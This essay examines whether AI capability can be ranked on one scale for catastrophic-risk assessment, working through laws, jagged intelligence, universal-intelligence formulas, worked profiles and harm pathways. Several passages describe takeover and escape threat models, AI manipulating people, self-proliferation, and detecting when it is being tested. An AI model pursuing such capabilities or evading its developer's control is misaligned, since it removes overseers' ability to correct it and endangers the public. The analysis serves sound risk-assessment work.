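# Whether AI capability can be treated as one dimension for risk assessment

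## The question and the terms it uses

Every few months, a developer finishes a new artificial intelligence (AI) system, and someone at the company, a government institute or a regulator has to assess whether it poses a greater catastrophic risk than the last one. Tests of particular dangerous abilities take time to design and run, so at first the assessor often has only one number, such as the amount of computation used in training or a combined score over many tests. A higher number reliably indicates greater danger only if AI capability behaves like a single quantity, at least as far as danger is concerned. If capability is a bundle of abilities that can change separately, a new system can be more dangerous than the last one despite a lower number, or no more dangerous despite a higher one.

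### Terms

A *capability* is something a system can do under good conditions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, defines the word similarly and includes how competently the system does it. Capability is separate from what a system tends to do and what its developer allows it to do. A model that can write working malware still has that capability if its developer has trained it to refuse, and anyone who gets around the refusals can use it.

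A *benchmark* is a standard test with a fixed set of tasks, which researchers use to compare AI systems. For example, researchers give AI models AIME 2025, the 2025 edition of an American mathematics contest for school students. A benchmark score is evidence about a capability, but sometimes poor evidence. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model may have seen the questions during training, in which case its score partly reflects memory.

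A *capability profile* lists a system's levels on several abilities without averaging them. Each ability is an *axis* with its own scale. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), gives an example with two axes. Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on AIME 2025, where the human contestants averaged 6.24. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%. To make the two gaps comparable, the paper divides each by the spread (standard deviation) of the human scores. This puts the model 1.99 standard deviations above an expert human average in mathematics and 1.02 below the human average in visual reasoning. Averaging those results gives 0.49, which wrongly suggests that the model is a little better than people at both tasks.

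A *capability index* is a single number computed from many test scores. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, at its medium setting, scored 141.96 on it.

A *narrow system* works in one domain and cannot attempt tasks outside it. A Go engine, for example, cannot take in a request to draft a phishing email, so its score on a persuasion test is missing rather than zero. A *general model*, such as a large language model, can attempt tasks in most domains, though it may do badly in some.

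For *catastrophic risk*, California's legislators wrote a usable definition into a 2025 law, Senate Bill 53. In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, through a single incident. The incident has to be of a listed kind:

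- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Each kind of incident has its own *harm pathway*, the sequence of steps from a system's abilities to a catastrophic outcome. A *dangerous capability* is an ability that a pathway requires. Detailed knowledge of virology matters a good deal for making a biological weapon but hardly at all for a model escaping its developer's control.

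A *threshold* is a level on some scale at which a developer or regulator must act. Under the California law, for example, the developer of a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys the model.

### Three claims in one sentence

The claim that AI capability is one dimension can mean at least three things, and people who disagree about it sometimes have different meanings in mind.

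The weakest claim is a *summary claim* that one number summarises the scores. Systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, so a reader can use a system's number to estimate most of its individual scores without large errors. Statisticians call the dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation a *general factor*, and the part of a score that it doesn't predict a *residual*. The claim is always about a particular set of systems and tests, and anyone with the table of scores can check it.

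A *common-cause claim* is that one underlying ability produces the scores. This is stronger than the summary claim, which can be true without it. For example, shoe size and reading scores rise together among schoolchildren because both rise with age. One number would summarise the pair quite well, even though no single ability underlies both. In AI, the equivalent of age may be money, since a developer with a larger budget can train a larger model and also collect more data and practice tasks in every subject.

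This matters most for abilities that nobody has tested. If one ability drives all the scores, an untested skill should improve along with the tested ones. But if scores rise together because developers have worked on all the tested skills, a skill they neglect may not improve, and a skill that one of them trains hard can run ahead. Reinforcement learning is a known mechanism for this second pattern. Companies now use it to improve their models by giving them thousands of problems and rewarding right answers. Metz (2026) explains in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* that this works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and less well in creative writing, philosophy and some of the sciences.

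The assessor from the opening paragraph needs a third claim, the *risk-ranking claim*, which is that a system with a higher number is more dangerous than one with a lower number. This doesn't follow from the summary claim, because even an index that correlates strongly with a dangerous capability can put many pairs of systems in the wrong order. Suppose the correlation across all existing systems is 0.9, so that the index accounts for 81% of the variation in the capability. If both quantities follow a joint normal distribution, the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen systems has *less* of the dangerous capability is arccos(0.9)/π, or about 14%. At a correlation of 0.7, it is about 25%. The error rate is higher still for systems with similar scores, and a new system and its immediate predecessor will often be closer on the index than a random pair.

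Even a perfect correlation would leave two further gaps. First, Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and both depend on things outside the model's capabilities, such as who has access to it and how well its safeguards hold. Second, different pathways to harm draw on different abilities, so there may be no single answer to which of two models is more dangerous. Morris and colleagues imagine one model that is very persuasive but factually unreliable, and another that is strong at cyberattacks and easy to talk out of its refusals. An assessor can rank the risks of these two models only after specifying which harm is in question.

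In the same paper, Morris and colleagues also give an argument for the other side. They argue that catastrophic acts such as planning a biological attack rarely rest on one narrow skill, because they take reasoning, coding and domain knowledge together. A rise in a model's general floor, the level it reaches across all abilities, should then make dangerous peaks more likely and give early warning of them. Morris and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and leave the measurement to later work. They also note that unevenness can raise or lower risk. A very uneven system may lack the breadth to carry out a long plan alone, which lowers the risk that it escapes control, but it may also lack the common sense to operate safely, which raises the risk of accidents and misuse. The floor argument seems right, but it only supports treating a higher index as a reason to test more rigorously, not as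 a ranking by danger.

### Where single scales are already in use

Lawmakers use training compute, the number of computing operations that go into building a model. Senate Bill 53 defines catastrophic risk by separate kinds of incident, but uses a single number, 10²⁶ operations, to decide whose models the law covers. Lawmakers seem to have known that this number could miss some risks, because they included a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may call for more legislation.

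The European Union's AI Act uses a lower figure, 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 51, reproduced in DATUREX's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a general-purpose model that took more than this to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, unless shown otherwise. In recital 111, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the legislators ask that thresholds and benchmarks be "strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk". This makes something close to the risk-ranking claim a requirement for thresholds. However, both laws use compute to decide which developers owe extra duties, and a rough filter can do that without correctly ranking the models above the threshold.

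Forecasters also use single scales. Some track a capability index from year to year. Others track the *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. Bengio and colleagues report that the time horizon for software tasks at an 80% success rate doubled about every seven months over six years, reaching 30 minutes. If that trend continues, they report, AI systems would handle tasks of several days by 2030. They also report that most of the evidence on the newer reasoning techniques comes from mathematics and programming, and that experts disagree about how far the gains will extend to other fields.

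### Jagged intelligence

The usual name for the difficulty with all such scales, "jagged intelligence", dates from a July 2024 post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher of OpenAI. He observed that the best language models could solve complex mathematics problems and yet got wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. According to O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Ethan Mollick replied within three minutes that he and his co-authors had written of a "jagged technological frontier" in a 2023 paper on knowledge workers. Karpathy answered that he might have come across it.

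The part of Karpathy's note relevant to measurement compares models with people. In the passage that Metz quotes, he wrote that in humans "a lot of knowledge and problem solving capabilities are all highly correlated", and that they improve together from birth to adulthood. In the models, some things worked extremely well and others failed catastrophically, and it was not always obvious which would be which. *Jaggedness* in this sense means that a model's profile is uneven when judged against human abilities. Morris and colleagues make this dependence on humans explicit. People also have peaks and valleys, and a model with the same ones would count as smooth.

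Bengio and colleagues use the same word in their February 2026 report and give examples. Leading systems scored over 90% on undergraduate-level examinations in subjects from chemistry to law, but they had trouble counting the objects in a picture, and a pop-up advertisement on a website could make them fail an entire task. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. Results also changed with the wording of the prompt and differed between test conditions and real use. Bengio and colleagues conclude that this makes it "difficult to assess general-purpose AI capabilities with a single metric". They also mention a related problem that is worse for safety work. Because performance depends so much on the examples and prompts a tester chooses, it is hard to prove that a system *cannot* do something dangerous.

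Jaggedness does not by itself refute the summary claim, though Mitchell (2026), in *Jagged Intelligence*, comes close to suggesting that it does when she writes that one kind of skill often predicts similar skills in humans but not in AI. Suppose three models score 30, 60 and 90 on a coding test and 10, 20 and 30 on a counting test, and that people average 60 on both. The strongest model is very jagged by human standards. Yet both tests rank the models in the same order, and because each model's counting score is a third of its coding score, one number per model is enough to give both scores. Jaggedness does undermine the inference, drawn from experience with people, that a model that can write the program can surely count the circles. This is a serious problem for assessors, because much informal reasoning about what a model "must" be able to do by now takes that form.

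Nobody has settled how long the unevenness will last. Karpathy, in *Jagged Intelligence*, thought the failures were not fundamental and would be fixed with more work, while Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calling the models' poor generalisation "a very fundamental thing". Some weaknesses do disappear, sometimes quickly. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% on the visual puzzles in the two-axis example above, somewhat above the human average, whereas its predecessor in that example had scored well below it. Metz reported that by April 2026 many of the weaknesses that Karpathy and others had pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 were gone. A list of things AI can't do may go out of date within a year or two, so an assessor has to measure the profile of the specific system being assessed.

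### The order of the work

To find out whether one number is enough, an assessor first decides what has to be ranked and for which harm pathways. The assessor then chooses the abilities those pathways require and measures the system on each one separately. The next step is to test how many dimensions the scores have and, if one dominates, to build an index and study its residuals. The assessor also has to check the index against the dangerous capabilities themselves. Narrow systems need separate treatment because most of their scores are missing. If a system achieves a striking result in a game, the assessor has to decide whether it is relevant to any harm pathway. Thresholds and forecasts come last because both depend on the chosen scale.

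## Deciding what the assessment has to rank

Suppose an assessor has scored three systems, P, Q and R, from 0 to 100 on four axes: general reasoning, skill at breaking into computers (cyber), biology, and the ability to carry out long tasks without help (autonomy). P and Q are general models. R is a narrow biology system that can't attempt most of the other tests, and the table shows zeros for those to keep the arithmetic simple.

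| System | Reasoning | Cyber | Biology | Autonomy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Q | 60 | 95 | 55 | 60 | 67.5 |
| R | 5 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 23.75 |

The mean ranks them P, Q, R. Before relying on that order, the assessor should know where it comes from.

### Total and partial orders

A *total order* ranks every pair of items. Any rule that gives each system a single number therefore ranks every pair of systems, apart from ties. A *partial order* ranks only some pairs. The obvious partial order for capability profiles is *dominance*. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every axis and better on at least one, and only then is it plainly more capable. Two systems are *incomparable* if each is better than the other on some axis.

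Among P, Q and R, every pair is incomparable. P leads Q on three axes but trails it on cyber, and R leads both on biology but trails them on the other three axes. The mean still produces a complete ranking because it gives each axis a quarter of the weight, a choice that the scores don't determine. If cyber had more than about 32% of the weight and the other axes shared the rest equally, Q would come first. A system that dominates another comes out ahead or level under any set of weights, but the order of an incomparable pair depends on the weights chosen.

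Dominance becomes rarer as the number of axes grows. If scores on different axes were independent, the chance that one of two randomly chosen systems dominates the other would be 2^(1−k) for k axes. That is 50% for two axes, 12.5% for four and 0.4% for nine. Real scores tend to rise together, so dominance is more common than this. If a single general factor determined every score, dominance would rank every pair and the choice of weights would not affect the order.

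### A single score for every machine

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a way of giving any possible machine one score. They treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything in which an agent can act and receive rewards, such as a game, and they require that the total reward never exceeds 1. The score of an agent π is

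Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer can simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The score is a weighted sum of results on infinitely many tests, and each extra bit of complexity halves a test's weight.

Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because equal weights on infinitely many environments can't add up to a finite total. They gave simple environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although there is a fourth-degree polynomial that fits all four numbers and gives 58. Tests weighted towards simple environments reward agents that reason like this, on average. *A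 Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. A more direct objection for risk assessment is that nobody has any reason to think catastrophes happen in the simplest environments.

The weights fall so quickly that an environment that takes 50 bits to describe counts about a billionth as much as one that takes 20. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Legg and Hutter apply the formula to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. It plays superbly, but chess is complex enough to have a small weight, and Deep Blue scores little in any other environment. They rank it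 below a very basic learning program that records which actions brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. This seems fair as a ranking of general intelligence, but the formula would still give Deep Blue a very low score if its one skill were designing pathogens.

The weights also depend on the programming language or, formally, the *reference machine* that runs the programs, because the length of the shortest program varies with it. The formula doesn't specify which one to use. Legg and Hutter conceded that a different reference machine can change how agents compare, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple.

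Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be arbitrarily large. They start with any policy that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing. They then define an environment that gives zero reward forever to an agent that departs from this policy, and choose a reference machine that puts nearly all the weight on that environment. By this measure, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy. Leike and Hutter call such reference machines unnatural, and nobody would choose one in good faith, but they report that an attempt to define a natural one had failed.

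Dominance also fails to rank agents if the list of tests has no limit. In the same paper, Leike and Hutter prove that across all computable environments no policy dominates any other. For any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards the first agent's choice where they diverge and punishes the second's. So even a partial order is useful only after someone has picked a limited list of axes, and a total order also needs weights.

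In practice nobody can compute Υ exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, warn that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. But the indexes that people do compute also depend on weights. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, define frontier models partly by their "average capabilities", and add in a footnote that calculating this average would take many judgement calls about which tests to include and how to weight them.

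### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

If the ranking depends on weights that somebody has to choose, one might conclude that no system is really smarter than any other. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) came close to this view in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website, The Technium. He was answering people who feared that AI would become smarter than humans and take over. He thought they were picturing intelligence as something like loudness, a single quantity that increases from small animals through human geniuses to machines.

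Kelly objected that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because there are many kinds of thinking, with many measures and no common one. A squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human can do. He inferred that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". He also argued from engineering that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialists at each task, and no one entity will do everything better than people do. He noted that after 200 years of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical activity.

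*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that "smarter" can have meaning even though intelligence may have many dimensions. It gives the example of playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at the position than the post's author because they are all far better at every component. Dominance of this kind gives "smarter than" a clear meaning for some pairs, even if it has none for others. A reader objected in the comments that people know the components of playing centre field but have no comparable list for intelligence. The objection is reasonable for intelligence in general but matters less to an assessor, who only needs the components of a particular harm.

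Kelly's trade-off argument amounts to a forecast that no AI will outperform humans at everything, and he could be right. But trade-offs mostly constrain designs with fixed resources. A developer with more computing power and data can build a model that improves on its predecessor in every capability. A general model can also lose to specialised software at every task and yet beat people at all of them.

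Philosophers have since defended a more careful version of Kelly's view. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) imagine a formula that scores a system's intelligence at 3.56, and argue that another formula, about as plausible, will always give a very different result. They conclude that nobody should infer broad ability from success on one kind of test, or a lack of general intelligence from one bizarre failure. They also say that a single scale loses a huge amount of information *to the extent that* abilities correlate weakly. That condition matters because the plausible formulas will mostly agree on the ranking if the abilities correlate strongly, and test scores can show whether they do.

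AI could still be dangerous whether or not its capability can be treated as one dimension. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) replies to people who dismiss the risk from superintelligence (an AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain) because intelligence isn't one-dimensional. He argues that an AI has to be superior only on the dimensions that the harm requires. He imagines an AI with the abilities needed to take over the world and no others, which would be worth worrying about even though it wouldn't count as superintelligent. In the abstract of his book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, he writes that such abilities could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence.

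Yoshua Bengio made a similar point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, when he presented the International AI Safety Report at a summit in India in February 2026. According to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), he said that if capabilities stay jagged there may be no "AGI moment", and that "we could well be in a world where AI already has these dangerous capabilities". He expected systems that would be "extremely stupid and weak in some ways and dangerous in the wrong hands". If he is right, an assessor who waits for a general index to reach the human level may start testing for dangerous capabilities too late.

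### Working back from the harm

The alternative is to start with a harm and ask what a system would have to be able to do to cause it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a notable lack of concrete, step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its current capabilities to a catastrophe. But several writers have listed the abilities that seem to matter most. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists "cognitive superpowers", and *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for an online reading group, summarises his list. Sotala writes of "crucial capabilities", and Shevlane and colleagues of "dangerous capabilities".

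| | Bostrom | Sotala | Shevlane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | An AI takes control of the world | World takeover, or a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths | Extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Abilities | Intelligence amplification, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, economic productivity | Social manipulation, cyberwarfare, biological warfare | Cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness, self-proliferation |
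| Level required | Well above the rest of civilisation combined | Depends on the harm and on the world's defences | No numerical level |

All three lists include breaking into computers and manipulating people, so an assessor who omits either needs a good reason. The lists differ mostly because the writers had different harms in mind. Bostrom wanted to know how an AI could defeat everyone else, so his list includes making money and improving its own intelligence. Sotala concentrated on abilities that could directly inflict major damage. Shevlane and colleagues cover both misuse by people and models that act against their developers' wishes. They include situational awareness, such as a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested, because of the second risk. They leave out generally useful abilities, such as understanding text, though these may also be relevant. By their standard, the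 reasoning axis in the table of P, Q and R would measure a supporting ability rather than a dangerous one.

The required level varies even more than the abilities do. An AI has one of Bostrom's superpowers only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the world. Sotala sets no fixed level, because how skilled an AI must be at biological warfare to pose a major risk depends on the world's biological defences. He adds that ordinary human intelligence can be enough, since whoever is authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war. The level at which an ability becomes dangerous can therefore fall while the model stays the same, for example if a country lets its defences weaken. The level also depends on the size of the harm being assessed. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so an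 assessor using it will usually need to set lower levels than any of these writers had in mind.

A profile can also change when one ability helps a system gain others. *Superintelligence 8* gives the example of an AI that uses strong AI research skills to build its own social skills. In the LessWrong discussion of that guide, a commenter suggests that an AI skilled at social manipulation could get human researchers to improve it, and that hacking could provide the money to pay them. If a system can act on its own, a low score on one axis may therefore limit the risk only temporarily.

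None of the lists is complete. Shevlane and colleagues describe theirs as non-exhaustive, and Sotala expects dangerous combinations that nobody knows about yet. The lists also cover only abilities, which don't automatically translate into power. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who asked whether a supercomputer might be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse. Davis criticised Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

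### Joint and single-ability pathways

A list of abilities leaves open how they combine. In a *joint pathway*, the system needs several abilities together. For example, a model might have to break into a series of computers and keep an operation going for weeks with nobody directing it. If it loses track of the plan after an hour, it will fail however well it can hack. The ability that is weakest relative to what the pathway requires sets the limit. An assessor can express this as a margin by subtracting the required level of each ability from the system's score and taking the smallest result. If the margin is zero or more, the pathway is open to that system.

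In a *single-ability pathway*, one ability is enough, either because the other steps are easy or because someone else takes care of them. Where there are several such pathways, the decisive ability is the one that is strongest relative to the level required. Most harms can happen in more than one way, so an assessor usually needs to take the smallest margin within each pathway and then the largest of those margins across pathways. Averaging the scores instead would allow a high score on one axis to make up for a low one elsewhere, which can't happen in a joint pathway, and low scores would obscure the one high score that is enough for a single-ability pathway.

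If one system dominates another, every pathway open to the weaker system is also open to the stronger one, as long as safeguards and users are the same. An assessor can rely on this without knowing the pathways. There is no such guarantee for incomparable systems, so the assessor has to know the pathways to rank them.

The distinction also affects probabilities. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that when a disaster needs several conditions at once, it can be no more probable than the least likely of them. When any one condition is enough, the disaster is at least as probable as the most likely of them. These probabilities also depend on how strongly the abilities are correlated. Suppose a developer's next model has a 50% chance of reaching a dangerous level in cyber and the same chance in autonomy. If the two are independent, the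 chance that it reaches both is 25%, and the chance that it reaches at least one is 75%. If they always rise together, both figures are 50%. A strong general factor would therefore make a model more likely to have all the abilities that a joint pathway needs, and less likely to be dangerous in only one.

Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several dangerous capabilities. As evidence that large-scale harm is hard to cause, they note that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that catastrophic acts draw on a broad range of skills. However, Shevlane and colleagues point out that the user, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply a missing ability. A trained virologist, for example, may need help with only one step, so the model would need only one ability where a model acting alone would need several.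 To assess misuse, the assessor therefore has to score the model together with its likely users. A model escaping its developer's control would need to have the abilities itself or find a way to obtain them.

Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capability profile would be sufficient for extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned (inclined to use its abilities harmfully).

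Often nobody knows whether a pathway to harm requires several capabilities together. If an assessor wrongly believes that an attack requires good laboratory planning, a low planning score will give false reassurance. If the attack has a requirement that nobody has noticed, the assessor will overestimate the danger. When the harm is catastrophic, the first mistake is usually worse, so assessors should probably not count a doubtful requirement as protection.

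### Ranking P, Q and R by pathway

The table below applies three tests to the invented systems. The first is a limit of 85 on cyber or biology, assuming that either ability at that level would be enough for a competent user to cause a catastrophe. The second is a joint pathway in which the system attacks computer networks without human direction, which requires cyber 60 and autonomy 65. The third is the same attack directed by a skilled criminal, who supplies all the autonomy.

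| System | Rank by mean | Reaches 85 on cyber or biology | Attack without direction | Attack directed by a criminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | No | Open, by 5 points | Open, by 10 points |
| Q | 2 | Yes, cyber 95 | Closed, 5 points short on autonomy | Open, by 35 points |
| R | 3 | Yes, biology 90 | Closed | Closed |

The limit of 85 catches Q and R but not P, the system with the highest mean. No cut-off on the mean can do the same, because any cut-off low enough to catch Q and R also catches P. No weighted average of the four axes puts both Q and R ahead of P either. R overtakes P only if biology has more than about three-quarters of the weight, and Q, which scores 55 on biology, then can't reach P's 70.

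For the undirected attack, the mean happens to rank P and Q correctly. P's even scores are an advantage on a joint pathway, but a high mean is only weak evidence of even scores. A system that scored 100 on reasoning, cyber and biology and 0 on autonomy would have a mean of 75, higher than P's, yet it could not carry out the attack. When a criminal directs the attack, both P and Q can carry it out, and Q exceeds the required capabilities by a much wider margin.

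An assessor with these results can rank the three systems for each pathway, but can't combine those rankings into one without deciding how likely and how harmful each pathway is. The result for the undirected attack is also sensitive to measurement error. P's autonomy score is 5 points above the requirement and Q's is 5 points below it, so if P's score were just over 5 points too high and Q's just over 5 points too low, Q could carry out the attack and P couldn't.

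## Choosing separate axes and measuring a system on each

The invented 0-to-100 scores for P, Q and R had no defined meaning, so there was no way to tell whether a 70 in cyber was comparable to a 70 in biology. An assessor with a real system needs axes with defined levels. Several groups have published schemes for this. Most of them wanted to measure how close AI is to human ability, rather than to assess a particular harm, so their measurement methods will probably be more useful to an assessor than their lists of axes.

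### Four schemes and what they leave out

Morris and colleagues sort possible axes into three kinds. *Cognitive abilities*, such as memory and reasoning, come from research on how minds work. Ten or twenty are usually enough, so a whole profile fits on one chart, but a list modelled on the human mind may miss skills that only machines have. *Practical skills*, such as coding, are easier to interpret but much harder to list. The US occupational database O*NET has 232 work activities, and its European counterpart ESCO has about 14,000 skills. *Deployed impacts* are the tasks people use AI for. Data on these exist only after release, too late to help decide whether a release is safe. Most published schemes use cognitive abilities, but most dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, are practical skills.

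*Levels of AGI* (2023), an earlier Google DeepMind paper with the same first author, has only two axes, depth and breadth. Depth is how well a system performs compared with people who have the relevant skill. An Emerging system performs about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent system matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th and a Virtuoso system the 99th, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Breadth is either narrow or general. The paper classed ChatGPT as Emerging and general, and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as Virtuoso and narrow.

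These axes are useful for describing progress towards AGI, but neither shows which domains a system is good at. The chess engine Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are both Superhuman and narrow, though only AlphaFold is relevant to biology. Morris and colleagues treat a general system's level as a minimum that it can exceed in some domains, so two Competent systems can have completely different strengths. They think a system whose minimum is only Emerging is less likely to have serious effects, because even a brilliant mathematical system probably needs some memory or planning to change much in the world. They leave open whether a Competent system with particular strengths could pose risks that people expect only at higher levels.

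*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its axes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading account of how human mental abilities fit together. It tests ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 would match a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. Mathematics rose from 4 to 10 and on-the-spot reasoning from 0 to 7, but both models scored 0 for long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a model could score 90 and still be severely impaired by an inability to store long-term memories.

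For an assessor worried about a model working alone for weeks, the zero for memory is less reassuring than it looks, because software around the model can keep notes and feed them back in.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sets out nine five-level scales in *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*. They cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. (*Metacognition* means monitoring one's own thinking, for example knowing what one doesn't know.) Each level has a written description, and experts judge which description fits existing systems. They put the language models of the time, GPT-4o and earlier, at about level 3 in language and level 2 in social interaction.

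Policy makers can read these levels quickly, but one OECD scale can combine abilities that a system has to different degrees. The experts put both ChatGPT 4o and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, at level 2 in social interaction, although ChatGPT has strong social memory but no body, and AIBO has a body but is worse at solving social problems. In problem solving, the experts put language models at level 3 for handling everyday wording and nearer level 1 for the kinds of problems they can solve. The social interaction scale is particularly awkward for risk assessment, because a language model's low level partly reflects its lack of a body, which it doesn't need to write manipulative messages.

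The most detailed scheme is ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", from *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). It has 18 axes, and a model's level on each comes from its answers to thousands of questions.

| Scheme | Axes | Where a system's level comes from | Main use | Missing for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
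| Levels of AGI | Depth and breadth | Percentile among skilled adults | Tracking progress towards AGI | Any specific domain |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten human cognitive abilities | Points on a set of tests | Judging distance from human ability | Hacking, persuasion, practical weapons work |
| OECD | Nine abilities, including robotics | Expert judgement against written descriptions | Education and employment policy | Hacking, weapons work, a separate axis for persuasion |
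| ADeLe | 18 demands a text question can make | Success on questions of rated difficulty | Explaining and predicting a model's results | Hacking, persuasion, long tasks with tools |

None of the four has an axis for cyber-offence, weapons acquisition or self-proliferation, which are all on the list of dangerous capabilities from Shevlane and colleagues. They do cover abilities that support capabilities on that list. For example, ADeLe's axis for natural science is relevant to biological weapons, and its axis for understanding other minds is relevant to manipulation. A high level on a supporting axis is a good reason to test the dangerous capability itself.

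Other lists include a cognitive framework that Google DeepMind released in March 2026. In a 2026 note urging other researchers to adopt ADeLe, the ADeLe Team call DeepMind's framework better grounded than the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, but object that neither has general scales of difficulty. They also say that the initial choice of axes isn't that important, provided someone checks how well the axes predict results. They have an interest in the comparison, but the advice seems sound for ordinary tasks. The choice matters more for risk assessment, because a set of axes can predict exam results very well without measuring hacking ability.

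### How ADeLe measures a level

Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions that a model gets right. That percentage depends on the questions as much as on the model, so a model that scores 70% on one set of logic questions and 50% on another hasn't necessarily shown more ability on the first. ADeLe rates the difficulty of every question on every axis, then finds how difficult the questions have to be before the model starts to fail.

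Eleven of the 18 axes are basic abilities, including attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and understanding other minds. Five are areas of knowledge, such as natural sciences and everyday life. The last two are features that make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. *Atypicality* is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books, in tests or on the internet, where the model could have memorised it. *Volume* reflects how long a competent person would need, so it is similar to a time horizon. Ten easy sums in one question take longer than one sum and give more chances to make a mistake, but they need no more mathematical ability. A 19th number, *unguessability*, is the chance that a guess is wrong, so it is 75% for a question with four options.

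For each axis, Zhou and colleagues wrote a rubric that describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+, with three example questions per level. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) should be able to answer a question at level l, which means nearly everyone at level 1, one person in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. The rule is meant to make a 4 on one axis comparable to a 4 on another, but they leave proper calibration to later work, and one of their examples fits the rule badly. They say the Sally-Anne test may be level 4 for understanding other minds. In this test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Most schoolchildren answer correctly, although the rule implies that only about one person in 1,000 should.

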